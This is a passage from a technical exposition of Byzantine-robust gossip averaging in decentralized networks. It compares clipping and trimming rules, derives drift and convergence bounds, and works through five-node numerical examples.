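The proof of the theorem is based on how each link changes the sum of squared distances from $\bar x^0$. For a small step, an honest link moves each of its two ends towards the other by $\eta\min(d_{ij},\tau)$ and lowers the sum by $2\eta\, d_{ij}\min(d_{ij},\tau)$. This decrease is $2\eta\, d_{ij}^2$ for an unclipped link and $2\eta\tau\, d_{ij}$ for a clipped link.

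Attackers can counteract this in two ways. They can spread the nodes apart, which raises the sum by at most $2\eta\tau\Delta_\infty\sum d_{ij}$, where $\sum d_{ij}$ is taken over all honest links, because their push is equivalent to a transfer of at most $\Delta_\infty\tau$ in the wrong direction on each honest link. They can also move the mean, which raises the sum by at most $2\eta\tau B D^t$, because there are $|\mathcal H|$ nodes, the drift is at most $D^t$, and the mean moves by at most $\eta B\tau/|\mathcal H|$ in the round.

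The harm to agreement, the harm to the mean, and the progress on clipped links all carry the factor $2\eta\tau$. Dividing it out gives the Global Clipping Rule. Under this rule, the progress on clipped honest links must at least offset all the harm the attackers can do, so any progress on unclipped links is net progress.

The remaining term is the overshoot from taking a step of finite size, which includes a term proportional to $\tau^2$ for each clipped link. The proof sets $\tau$ equal to one of the honest differences, so that at least one unclipped link has length $\tau$, and bounds the overshoot by the gain from the unclipped links. If the step size is below the limit, the overshoot cancels at most half of that gain, which is why the theorem has $\eta$ where the account above has $2\eta$. Keeping the overshoot within this bound also requires a smaller step as the number of honest links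 grows.

The theorem guarantees that taking part cannot leave a node in a worse-off network, at any stage and for any starting values. Plain gossip cannot guarantee this with even one attacker present. However, the theorem gives no convergence rate and no bound on the nodes' final error, and even a network that never communicates satisfies it.

### Five nodes under the rule

In the worked example, the ten honest differences are four 1s, three 2s, two 3s and a 4, which sum to 20. Since $\Delta_\infty=0.4$, clipped differences must add up to at least 8 before any allowance for drift. There are five Byzantine links, so the step-size limit is

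$$\eta=\frac{1}{(1+10\times0.6)\times5}=\frac1{35},$$

and the drift term in the first round is $B\,D^0=5\tau/35=\tau/7$.

| Threshold in the first round | Honest links clipped | Sum of clipped differences | Required sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 10 | 20 | less than 8.15 | yes |
| from 1 to just below 2 | 6 | 16 | less than 8.29 | yes |
| from 2 to just below 3 | 3 | 10 | less than 8.43 | yes |
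| from 3 to just below 4 | 1 | 4 | at least 8.42 | no |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | at least 8.57 | no |

The rule allows any threshold below 3. It is stricter than necessary because it leaves out the progress on unclipped links. A threshold of 4 violates it, but with $\eta=1/35$ the total error would still fall from 2 to at most 1.72 under any attack.

The step size is the more serious restriction. Plain gossip on these five nodes can use $\eta=1/5$, which is seven times larger. With $\tau=2$ and $\eta=1/35$, the theorem guarantees that one round reduces the total error from 2 to at most 1.91. The worst attack, which pushes each node away from 0, leaves it at 1.74. With $\eta=1/5$ and the same threshold, the same attack leaves it at 0.576. The gap between the two step sizes grows quickly with the size of the network. A complete network of 100 honest nodes with one Byzantine neighbour each has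 4,950 honest links, and the limit on the step size is about 1/485,000, while plain gossip would use 1/100. At that limit, a round without clipping would close about 1/5,000 of the distance to the mean.

This conflicts with the earlier finding that a large step and a small threshold work best for a given amount of drift. The limit is partly an artifact of the proof, which also gives a finer limit that depends on how many links are clipped. For the five nodes with $\tau=2$, the finer limit allows $\eta=1/16$.

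Suppose the attackers push every node upward in every round, $\eta$ is still $1/35$, and the nodes always use the largest honest difference that the rule allows. The threshold starts at 2 and falls to 1.31 by the fifth round. In the sixth, the accumulated drift term rules out the difference the nodes would otherwise have used, so they use a smaller one, 1.09. After 19 rounds no honest difference satisfies the rule, and the nodes stop because there is no longer a guarantee that moving closer would be worth the extra drift. They then hold about 0.01, 0.27, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.86. The total error is 0.27, of which 0.19 is squared drift and 0.08 is disagreement.

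### What the nodes would have to know

The example has assumed that the nodes know the ten honest differences. In practice they see fifteen and cannot tell which five come from Byzantine links. Gaucher and colleagues suggest setting aside the $B$ largest differences in the network, working out from the rest how many links the rule needs to clip, and then clipping that many plus $B$. Even if every Byzantine link is among those clipped, enough honest links are clipped too. The nodes need not know $B$ exactly, because an overestimate only makes them clip more.

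Attackers can exploit this caution by sending values close to the receiver's own. Suppose that each Byzantine message in the five-node example repeats the receiver's value, so that five of the fifteen differences are 0. The nodes then set aside the five largest differences, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, which all come from honest messages. The remaining differences are a 2, four 1s and five 0s. They sum to 6, so the clipped part has to exceed 2.4. The 2 alone is not enough, so the threshold has to drop below 1 instead of below 3.

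With other starting values, the same tactic stops the network altogether. Gaucher and colleagues give an example in which one honest node holds 1, all other honest nodes hold 0, and the Byzantine nodes report 0. There are more Byzantine links than the node holding 1 has honest neighbours. On the five fully linked nodes, that node has four honest neighbours, and there are five Byzantine links. The only non-zero differences are on its five links, four of them honest. Once the nodes have set aside the five largest differences, only zeros are left, so no positive threshold satisfies the rule and no node changes its value. The honest average is 0.2, and the total error stays at 0.16.

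The freeze happens because the nodes don't know which of them are honest. If they knew the honest differences, which sum to 4, the required sum would be about 1.6, and any threshold below 1 would be allowed. Since they don't, they have to assume that all the suspicious links could be the Byzantine ones, even though these links all meet at one node that has a single Byzantine neighbour. $B$ counts attackers' links across the whole network, and a shared threshold cannot use the fact that they are spread out. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that no shared threshold can guarantee agreement among honest nodes without unrealistic extra assumptions.

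The need for coordination is itself a drawback. All honest nodes must use the same $\tau$ in each round, and that $\tau$ depends on differences across the entire network, which they must collect while attackers take part. Gaucher and colleagues reply that the nodes need only an upper bound on one number, which can be much easier to agree on than the average of long vectors. They also present the rule as a baseline for what honest nodes could achieve if coordination were easy. The upper-bound argument is reasonable for a model with a million parameters, but it is weak for a sensor network averaging single numbers, where agreeing on the threshold is about as hard as the original task.

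A simplified version of the rule avoids collecting the differences and only counts clipped links. Every clipped difference is at least $\tau$ and every unclipped one at most $\tau$, so it is enough to clip at least

$$\Delta_\infty|\mathcal E_{\mathcal H}|+\frac{B\,D^t}{\tau^t}$$

honest links. In the first round of the five-node example this is $4+1/7$, so at least five links. The sixth-largest difference is a 2, like the fifth, so the threshold has to be below 2 and clips six. The trouble comes later, because the drift term is now divided by the current threshold. If $\tau$ shrinks by a seventh in each round, as the honest differences do when gossip runs unclipped at $\eta=1/35$, the count exceeds the ten available links after 13 rounds. In their simulations on 20 fully linked nodes, Gaucher and colleagues found the approximation too loose to be useful, as it generally gave a threshold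 of 0, whereas the full rule performed well against the strongest attacks.

The full rule also fails on sparse networks. Gaucher and colleagues tested 15 honest nodes on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up, together with one more honest node linked to all of them. Every honest node also had two Byzantine neighbours. On this network $\Delta_\infty$ is about 1.5. The clipped differences are a subset of all the honest differences, so their sum cannot reach 1.5 times the total, and the rule sets the threshold to 0 from the first round. The same 16 honest nodes on a complete network would have $\Delta_\infty=0.25$. The guarantee that the error never rises is therefore available mainly on networks where every honest node is linked to most of the others. On sparser networks, any averaging requires each node to set its own threshold from its neighbours.

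## A separate threshold at each node

ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, already gives each node its own threshold $\tau_i$. Their update has no separate step size. The weights $W_{ij}$ that each honest node $i$ uses, including the weight $W_{ii}$ on its own value, sum to 1. Setting $W_{ij}=\eta w_{ij}$ for the neighbours gives the update used so far.

### ClippedGossip and its oracle threshold

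With weights that add up to 1, the Byzantine weight $b$ is a share of everything a node listens to. Let $V$ be the disagreement before a round. He and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold,

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^{t+1}-\bar x^t\|^2\le\big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt b\big)^2V,\qquad \|\bar x^{t+1}-\bar x^t\|^2\le c^2\,b\,V .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fraction by which a round of honest gossip shrinks the distance to the mean, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. If the honest nodes already agree, $V$ is zero and they stay where they are. If there are no attackers, the first bound reduces to the ordinary gossip bound. When there are attackers and the honest nodes disagree, the theorem guarantees progress only while $c\sqrt b<\gamma$, so a poorly connected network tolerates much less Byzantine weight than a well-connected one.

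The suitable threshold for node $i$ is the $\sqrt{A_i/b(i)}$ given earlier, where $A_i$ is the weighted sum of squared distances from the node to its honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues call it an *oracle* threshold, because computing it requires knowing which neighbours are honest. Summing over all the neighbours instead does not work. In the worked example, the node at −2 has $A_i=30$ and a threshold of about 5.5. If it also counted a Byzantine message at distance $D$, the threshold would become $\sqrt{30+D^2}$, which is always more than $D$, so the node would never clip the attacker. In model training, the formula also averages over the random noise in the neighbours' gradients, which a node cannot directly know.

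For their experiments, He and colleagues set each node's threshold to a top percentile of the distances to its closest neighbours. They report that this gives a value slightly below the theoretical one and that small changes in the threshold made little difference to training. Gaucher and colleagues, who tested the rule in 2024, restate it as clipping one message more than the number of Byzantine neighbours. The rule can be applied without an oracle, but no theorem covered it.

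### Clipping twice the Byzantine weight

The replacement keeps the idea of ranking messages by distance and changes the count. Each node lowers its threshold until the messages at or beyond it weigh $2b$:

$$\tau_i=\max\Big\{\tau\ge0:\ \sum_{j:\ \|x_j-x_i\|\ge\tau}w_{ij}\ \ge\ 2b\Big\}.$$

With unit weights, $\tau_i$ is the distance to the $2b$-th farthest neighbour. A node with fewer than $2b$ neighbours sets its threshold to zero and keeps its current value. Gaucher and colleagues introduced this threshold in 2024 as the *Local Clipping Rule*, and their 2025 paper uses it under the name CS₊. A node needs a value for $b$ and the distances to its neighbours, and it can compute those distances from the messages it has already received.

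To see why the count is twice $b$, recall that the bound on the error $e_i$ in one node's update, the shortfall on honest messages plus the attackers' push, is lowest when the clipped *honest* messages weigh $b$. The node cannot count honest messages, but it can count messages. Among the farthest ones, of total weight $2b$, at most $b$ can be Byzantine, so honest messages make up at least $b$. Each unit of Byzantine weight, which can push the node by at most $\tau_i$, is then matched by a unit of honest weight at distance $\tau_i$ or more. Adding the two terms, the push disappears into the honest distances:

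$$\|e_i\|\;\le\!\!\sum_{\text{honest } j \text{ among the farthest}}\!\! w_{ij}\,\|x_j-x_i\| .$$

The right-hand side no longer contains any quantity that the attackers choose. The distances to some honest neighbours bound the error, which vanishes as the honest nodes' values approach one another.

Attackers can still influence the threshold, but with unit weights it always lies between the $b$-th and the $2b$-th largest honest distance. If all the Byzantine messages are far from the node's own value, they take the first $b$ places and the threshold is the $b$-th largest honest distance, which is what a node with an oracle would choose. If they are all close to it, honest messages fill all $2b$ places and the node clips more of them than it needs to. An attacker therefore has to choose between pulling the node's value strongly and making the node clip more honest messages.

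In 2025 Gaucher and colleagues put a number on the quality of such rules. A rule has constant $\rho$ if, whatever the messages,

$$\|e_i\|^2\le\rho\,b\sum_{j\in\mathcal H}w_{ij}\|x_j-x_i\|^2 .$$

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the bound above gives $\rho=2$ for the $2b$ rule, since the honest messages in the sum weigh at most $2b$. An oracle that clips honest weight $b$ achieves $\rho=1$, and no rule can do better. The $2b$ rule's $\rho$ is twice as large because a node using it does not know which nodes are honest.

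The existing proof gives only $\rho=4$ for the oracle threshold of ClippedGossip, which makes it look worse than a rule without an oracle. This constant is loose. The proof bounds the length $(d-\tau)_+$ that clipping removes from a message of length $d$ by $d^2/\tau$, but $d^2/(4\tau)$ suffices because $(d-2\tau)^2\ge0$. The sharper bound lowers the constant to $25/16$, and also halving the threshold lowers it to 1.

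For a node without an oracle, two is not quite the best multiple. Suppose a node clips messages of weight $kb$ for some $k>1$. Honest messages then make up between $(k-1)b$ and $kb$ of that weight, and the same reasoning gives

$$\rho=\max\Big(k,\ \frac1{k-1}\Big).$$

Clipping more increases the first term because the node loses more honest information, while clipping less increases the second because too little honest weight remains to keep the threshold low. The best compromise is $k\approx1.62$, with $\rho\approx1.62$, and $k=2$ is a convenient value close to it.

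The formula also shows why clipping $b+1$ messages is a problem. This rule gives $k=1+1/b$, so it matches clipping $2b$ messages when $b=1$, but $\rho$ equals $b$ from $b=2$ onwards. For example, a node might have three Byzantine neighbours far away, one honest neighbour at distance 10, and other honest neighbours that all hold the node's own value. If it clips four messages, its threshold is 10, and the attackers together push with a force of 30. If it clips six, the threshold is 0, and it loses only the honest difference of 10.

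Gaucher and colleagues note that Allouah and colleagues independently arrived at the same threshold for training with a central server, but clip the messages before passing them to another robust rule. In a network, the rule consists only of clipping the messages and summing them.

### The five nodes over several rounds

In the earlier example of five fully linked honest nodes with $\eta=1/5$, each node has one Byzantine neighbour that always reports a value far above the node's own. Since $2b=2$ and the Byzantine message is the farthest, each node's threshold is its largest honest difference.

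| Round | Thresholds | Honest values after the round | Disagreement | Squared drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.0224 | 0.4096 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.72, 0.68, 0.72, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.0004 | 0.4956 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.04 at every node | 0.712 at every node | 0 | 0.5069 | 0.507 |

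No node shortens an honest message in any of these rounds, so the honest messages alone would bring every node to the current mean. The attacker's push then raises node $i$ by $\tau_i/5$. The nodes at the two ends have the largest thresholds, so they rise the most. After the third round the honest nodes agree exactly on 0.712, although the average of their initial values is 0. Every threshold is then zero, so the attacker cannot move them again.

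The total error falls in the first round and rises in the next two. If the drift is already $D$ and a round moves the mean a further $m$ in the same direction, the squared drift grows by $2Dm+m^2$. In the first round $D$ is zero, so moving the mean by 0.64 adds 0.41 to the squared drift, while the round removes 1.98 of disagreement. In the second round the mean moves only 0.064, but the drift is already 0.64, so the squared drift grows by 0.086, which is more than the 0.022 of disagreement left to remove.

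The same pattern occurs with other numbers. Under this rule the thresholds, and with them the movement of the mean, shrink in proportion to the distances between the nodes, while disagreement shrinks with the *square* of those distances. Once the nodes are close together compared with the drift they have already suffered, another round under a steady push adds more error than it removes. The next section covers how large the accumulated drift can become in general. In the 2024 simulations of Gaucher and colleagues, with 16 honest and two Byzantine nodes all linked to one another and a steady push, the total error did not fall steadily under any of the local rules either. The shared threshold ended with the lowest error, although its nodes never agreed.

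The direction of the push doesn't affect the total error in the first round. If the attackers push the negative nodes down and the others up, the nodes land on −0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total error is again 0.432, but nearly all of it is now disagreement, which later rounds can repair. If the attackers keep pushing the nodes apart, the total error falls to about 0.098 in the second round, whereas it rises to 0.496 under the steady upward push.

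The 0.432 is higher than the 0.32 left by a shared threshold of 2 after one round of the upward push, but nobody could have known in advance that 2 was a good choice. ClippedGossip's oracle thresholds, which range from 3.2 to 5.5 here, would have left 0.8.

### Drift from unequal clipping

All the drift in that example came from the attackers' push. Separate thresholds add a second source of drift, because the two ends of an honest link can then move by different amounts. Gaucher and colleagues call this the *asymmetric clipping bias*. In their dual description, they have to split every link into two one-way links, each with its own running total, and the two totals need not cancel.

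Suppose the five honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so their average is 0.2, and each node's Byzantine neighbour repeats that node's own value and so exerts no push. A node at 0 is at distances 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 from its neighbours. Its threshold is the second largest of these, 0, so it gives no weight to the node at 1. The node at 1 is at distance 1 from four neighbours and 0 from the fifth, so its threshold is 1 and it clips nothing. It moves four fifths of the way to 0 in each round, reaching 0.2, then 0.04, and so on. Because its links to the other four honest nodes change only its own value, the honest average falls from 0.2 to 0 in the limit, a squared drift of 0.04.

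These starting values froze the network under the shared threshold, with a total error of 0.16. With separate thresholds, the nodes agree and the error ends at 0.04, though it was lower, at 0.032, after the first round.

The four nodes at 0 have no safe alternative to ignoring the honest node at 1. Suppose instead that the node reporting 1 is Byzantine and the sixth node, which reports 0, is honest. The four nodes receive exactly the same messages as before, but now all the honest nodes already agree, so an $r$-robust algorithm must leave them unchanged. An algorithm that is $r$-robust whichever of the six nodes is Byzantine must therefore keep the four nodes at 0 in the original case too. With those four nodes fixed at 0, the lowest possible total error is 0.032. The $2b$ rule reaches it after one round, but its error then rises.

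Asymmetric clipping shifts the honest average when the honest values are skewed, with a few nodes far out on one side. With the symmetric values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a Byzantine neighbour that again repeats each node's own value, the thresholds are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The nodes move to −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Clipping is still uneven, but the amounts clipped on the two sides of the mean cancel, so the average does not drift.

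### Agreement at a steady rate

Against all this, separate thresholds offer something the shared threshold could not, a proof that the honest nodes converge to agreement. In the 2024 version of their work, Gaucher and colleagues take unit weights, write $\delta=b/\mu_{\max}$ for the corruption ratio, and assume

$$\delta\le\frac{\gamma^2}{4},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad b\le\frac{\gamma\,\mu_2}{4},$$

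where $\gamma$ is now the spectral gap $\mu_2/\mu_{\max}$ of the honest network. With the step size $\eta=2/(\mu_{\max}+\mu_2)$ and the Local Clipping Rule, the disagreement $V^t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\sqrt{V^{t+1}}\le\Big(1-\frac{2\gamma}{1+\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{2\sqrt\delta}{\gamma}\Big)\Big)\sqrt{V^t}.$$

When the condition holds with room to spare, the factor is below 1 and the disagreement vanishes at a geometric rate, whatever the attackers do. The drift never exceeds

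$$\|\bar x^t-\bar x^0\|\le\frac{2\sqrt\delta}{\gamma-2\sqrt\delta}\,\sqrt{V^0}.$$

The proof sums the one-node bound with $\rho=2$ over all honest nodes. This counts every honest link twice, once from each end, so the factor $2b$ becomes $4b$, which multiplies the sum of squared differences across links. That sum is at most $\mu_{\max}$ times the spread of the nodes around their mean, so the combined errors of one round have a length of at most $2\sqrt{b\mu_{\max}}$ times the square root of the spread. Honest gossip with the step size above would multiply the distance to the mean by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, and adding the error term gives the stated factor.

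The drift bound follows from the same estimate. In one round the mean moves by at most $4\sqrt\delta/(1+\gamma)$ times the current root disagreement. The disagreement shrinks geometrically, so the total movement is finite. The estimate treats every shortened honest message as possible drift, so it covers asymmetric clipping as well as the push. This keeps the argument short but makes the bound rather loose.

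In the five-node example, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, which is below the limit of $\gamma^2/4=0.25$. The theorem's step size is $1/5$, the same as the one used throughout, and the guaranteed factor is about 0.89, so the disagreement must fall by at least a fifth per round. Under the upward push, it fell by 99 per cent in the first round. The bound on the drift is about 12, while the actual drift was 0.712. The bound grows to infinity as $\delta$ approaches $\gamma^2/4$.

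For a complete network, the condition allows each honest node one Byzantine neighbour for every four honest nodes in the network. The condition is much stricter on sparse networks. For the five nodes in a line, $\gamma\approx0.106$ and $\mu_2\approx0.38$, so it permits a Byzantine weight of only about 0.01, while a single attacker on an ordinary link has weight 1. Their 2025 analysis of the same rule removes the factor $\gamma$ from the condition.

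The theorem's step size also depends only on the honest network, which no node can identify. Gaucher and colleagues (2025) allow any step up to $1/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the honest network's largest eigenvalue. The nodes can stay within this limit by using the largest eigenvalue of the whole network instead, since removing the Byzantine nodes can only lower it. For the six fully linked nodes, this reduces the step slightly, from $1/5$ to $1/6$. The shared threshold needed a step of $1/35$ for its guarantee on the same network.

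### When the nodes guess wrong

A node does not know $b$ either. Gaucher and colleagues suggest fixing a number $\hat b$ of Byzantine neighbours to tolerate and clipping $2\hat b$ messages at each node. The theorem then holds with $\hat b$ in place of $b$, as long as no honest node has more than $\hat b$ Byzantine neighbours and $\hat b$ satisfies the condition.

Guessing high is safe but makes averaging less accurate and slower. The table shows the total error of the five nodes after one round, starting from the values −2 to 2, for different guesses with $\eta=1/5$.

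| Assumed number of Byzantine neighbours | Total error, no Byzantine neighbours | Total error, one at each node pushing up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

With no attackers, each increase in the guess makes the nodes discard more good information. At a guess of 3 they would have to clip six messages, which is more than they receive, so their values stop changing. The right-hand column, with one attacker, is less regular. Guessing two happens to give a slightly smaller error than guessing one, because the lower thresholds also weaken the attacker's push. However, they leave the nodes much farther apart, with a disagreement of about 0.30 instead of 0.02.

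Underestimating the Byzantine weight, by contrast, can cause a sudden jump in error once the true weight reaches $2\hat b$, because the attackers can then fill every clipped place themselves and set the threshold wherever they like. Suppose each of the five nodes has two Byzantine neighbours but allows for only one. Both attackers report a value 1,000 above the node's own, and these are the two farthest messages. The threshold is the second-largest distance, which is 1,000, so the node clips nothing. All five nodes end up at 400.

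Before that point, the rule degrades gradually. Clipping $2\hat b$ messages when there are $b$ attackers amounts to using $k=2\hat b/b$ in the formula for $\rho$. If a node has three Byzantine neighbours but assumes two, $k$ is $4/3$ and $\rho$ rises from 2 to 3. The honest nodes still ignore the attackers once they agree among themselves, but the network has to be better connected for the same guarantee. A node that is unsure of $b$ therefore has good reason to overestimate it, but not by so much that it clips most of its neighbours, because that does harm in every round, even when no one attacks.

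## How the drift adds up over many rounds

After three rounds of the $2b$ rule, the five honest nodes in the worked example agreed on 0.712, and no later message could move them. The total shift attackers can cause in the honest mean before the nodes agree depends on how much they can shift it each round and how fast the honest nodes approach one another. Gaucher and colleagues (2025) bound both quantities for a family of rules that includes clipping, which shortens distant messages, and trimming, which discards them.

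### Any rule that sums well enough

In plain gossip, node $i$ adds up the weighted differences $z_j=x_j-x_i$ between its neighbours' values and its own. A robust version replaces this sum with some other function $F$ of the same differences. $F$ is a *$(b,\rho)$-robust summation* if, for any vectors and weights, and for every subset $S$ of the messages that leaves out a total weight of at most $b$,

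$$\Big\|F-\sum_{j\in S}w_j z_j\Big\|^2\le\rho\, b\sum_{j\in S}w_j\|z_j\|^2 .$$

$S$ is the set of honest neighbours. The node does not know which neighbours are honest, so the inequality must hold for every candidate $S$. The constant $\rho$ is the one used earlier to compare clipping thresholds. A rule with no outside knowledge cannot have $\rho$ below 1. For example, suppose a node has two neighbours on links of weight 1, at differences of $+1$ and $-1$, and either may be Byzantine. Then $F$ must be within $\sqrt\rho$ of both $+1$ and $-1$, which requires $\rho\ge1$.

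The rule acts on differences because robust averages of neighbours' values are biased on sparse networks. The bias can keep honest nodes from agreeing even without attackers. In one example, five honest nodes on a line start at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and in each round every node takes the median of its own value and its neighbours' values. The three inner nodes never move, since each already holds the median of its neighbourhood. The two end nodes move gradually towards −1 and 1. The network settles at −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, with a disagreement of 0.8, while plain gossip would bring every node to 0.

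The right-hand side of the definition measures the honest vectors' distance from zero, which here means from the node's own value. The usual criterion for robust averaging on a server measures their distance from their own mean. This is stricter because it requires an exact answer whenever the honest vectors are equal. Any average that meets the stricter criterion is also a robust summation, but often with a large constant $\rho$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists coefficients for the standard averages. For eleven vectors, one of them Byzantine, these give $\rho\approx11$ for the trimmed mean that drops extreme values in each coordinate, 49 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest summed distance to all vectors), and 100 for Krum, which selects the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. The rules discussed so far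 have $\rho$ between 1 and 4.

### One round as gossip with an error

Let $V$ be the disagreement before a round, and take $\mu_2$ and $\mu_{\max}$ from the honest network, as before. If $2\rho b\le\mu_2$ and $\eta\le1/\mu_{\max}$, then after one round

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^{+}-\bar x\|^2\le\big(1-\eta(\mu_2-2\rho b)\big)V,\qquad \|\bar x^{+}-\bar x\|^2\le 2\rho b\,\eta\,V .$$

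Here $\bar x$ is the honest mean before the round. The left side of the first bound is the total error measured from that mean, so it already includes the round's squared drift.

The proof treats the round as ordinary gossip among the honest nodes with an error added:

$$X^{+}=(I-\eta L)X+\eta E .$$

Row $i$ of $E$ is the error $e_i$ in node $i$'s update. Let $Q$ be the sum of $w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ over honest links. Summing the robustness inequality over all honest nodes counts each link twice, so $\|E\|^2\le2\rho b\,Q$.

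Now follow one eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue $\mu>0$. If the values have component $a$ along it and the error has component $\varepsilon$, the new component is $(1-\eta\mu)a+\eta\varepsilon$. This is a weighted average of $a$ and $\varepsilon/\mu$, with weights $1-\eta\mu$ and $\eta\mu$. The condition on the step size ensures that neither weight is negative. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

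$$\big((1-\eta\mu)a+\eta\varepsilon\big)^2\le(1-\eta\mu)a^2+\frac{\eta}{\mu}\varepsilon^2 .$$

Summed over all these eigenvectors, the terms $\eta\mu a^2$ give $\eta Q$, which is the progress that gossip makes. The error terms cost at most $\eta/\mu_2$ times the squared error. The remaining part of $E$ is common to all nodes and shifts the mean. It contributes $\eta^2\varepsilon^2$, which is no more than $\eta\varepsilon^2/\mu_2$. Together,

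$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^{+}-\bar x\|^2\le|\mathcal H|V-\eta\,Q\Big(1-\frac{2\rho b}{\mu_2}\Big),$$

and $Q\ge\mu_2|\mathcal H|V$ completes the first bound. For the second, the squared shift of the mean is at most $\eta^2\|E\|^2/|\mathcal H|$, and $Q\le\mu_{\max}|\mathcal H|V$.

The 2024 proof for the $2b$ rule converted $Q$ into disagreement twice, using $\mu_{\max}$ to bound the attackers' harm and $\mu_2$ to bound the progress, which introduced a factor $\gamma=\mu_2/\mu_{\max}$. Here harm and progress are both multiples of $Q$, so the factor disappears. For five nodes in a line, the Byzantine weight that the $2b$ rule provably tolerates rises from about 0.01 to about 0.095, which is still less than a tenth of the weight of one ordinary link.

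For the five fully connected nodes with one Byzantine neighbour each, $\rho=2$ and $\eta=1/5$. By the theorem, the total error after one round is then at most 1.6, down from 2, and the squared drift is also at most 1.6. Under the upward push, the total error was 0.432 and the squared drift was 0.41.

### Why the sum is finite

Since each round's guarantee is relative to the mean at its start, disagreement and drift have to be followed separately over many rounds. Set $\eta=1/\mu_{\max}$ and define the corruption ratio as $\delta=2\rho b/\mu_2$, which must be below 1. Disagreement then shrinks geometrically,

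$$V^t\le\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)^t\,V^0 ,$$

and the mean moves in each round by at most $\sqrt{\gamma\delta}$ times the square root of the disagreement that is left. As in the 2024 proof, the lengths of these movements form a geometric series. With $\alpha=1-\gamma(1-\delta)$, the series sums to at most $\sqrt{\gamma\delta V^0}/(1-\sqrt\alpha)$, and simplifying gives

$$\|\bar x^t-\bar x^0\|^2\le\frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}\,V^0\qquad\text{for every }t .$$

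Attackers can only work with the disagreement that remains, and it runs out.

Even when the drift is finite, nodes may do worse by averaging than by not communicating. Nodes that never communicate keep a total error of $V^0$. Once $4\delta/(\gamma(1-\delta)^2)$ exceeds 1, the theorem no longer rules out a larger error for nodes that average until they agree. Ignoring constants, Gaucher and colleagues put the boundary at $\gamma\le\delta$, but the constants matter in small networks. On a complete network $\gamma=1$, and this expression stays below 1 only while $\delta$ is under about 0.17. With the $2b$ rule and one Byzantine neighbour per honest node, that requires at least 24 honest nodes, whereas the single-round guarantee requires only five.

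### Clipping, trimming and nearest neighbours

Trimming sorts the messages by distance, discards the farthest ones up to a total weight of $b$, and adds up the rest. Its proven constant is worse than clipping's, even though discarded messages have no influence. The table compares the rules on a complete network with links of weight 1. The last column gives the bound on the final squared drift, as a multiple of the starting disagreement, for 100 honest nodes with one Byzantine neighbour each.

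| Rule | Needs to know who is honest | $\rho$ | Honest nodes required for the one-round guarantee | Bound on final squared drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip honest messages of weight $b$ | yes | 1 | more than $2b$ | 0.08 |
| Clip messages of total weight $2b$ | no | 2 | more than $4b$ | 0.17 |
| Oracle threshold of ClippedGossip | yes | 4 | more than $8b$ | 0.38 |
| Trim messages of total weight $b$ | no | 4 | more than $8b$ | 0.38 |

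Trimming can produce a larger error than clipping. For example, a node at 0 might have one honest neighbour at 10, several honest neighbours at 0, and a Byzantine neighbour that reports −9.99. Trimming one message removes the honest 10 and keeps the Byzantine message, so the sum is −9.99 instead of 10, an error of almost 20. The $2b$ rule clips both messages to length 9.99, so they cancel and the error is 10. Trimming does worse because a Byzantine message survives it only if an honest message at least as long is removed, and both contribute their full length to the error. With clipping, a Byzantine message that gets through at length $\tau$ is matched by an honest message that also keeps length $\tau$ and loses only the excess.

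In the proofs, the error from trimming is at most twice the summed length of the discarded honest messages, which have total weight at most $b$. Squaring gives a factor of $2^2\cdot b$. The error from clipping is at most the summed length of the clipped honest messages, but these may have total weight up to $2b$. The example shows that the 4 for trimming is almost exact. The 4 for the ClippedGossip threshold falls to $25/16$ with the sharper inequality given earlier, so the two rules should not be ranked equally in the table.

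The five fully linked nodes show the same difference. Each has one Byzantine neighbour and $\eta=1/5$. The entries are total errors after one round, starting from a total error of 2, with ties in distance broken in the way that is worst for the node.

| What the Byzantine neighbours send | Clip $2b$ | Trim $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| A value far above every node | 0.432 | 0 |
| A value above the node, just nearer than its farthest honest neighbour | 0.432 | 0.928 |
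| The same distance, but pushing each node away from 0 | 0.432 | 1.728 |

Trimming removes a crude attack completely but does poorly against a tuned one. Gaucher and colleagues warn that simulations with badly designed attacks can therefore make trimming look more robust than it is.

On a complete network, trimming is the same as *nearest-neighbour averaging*, which *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduced for training models. A node drops the $f$ received vectors farthest from its own, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine nodes it allows for, and averages the rest with its own. With $n$ nodes and weights of $1/(n-f)$, adding up the kept differences and taking a full step gives exactly that average. In the table above, each node averages its own value with the four nearest of the five it receives.

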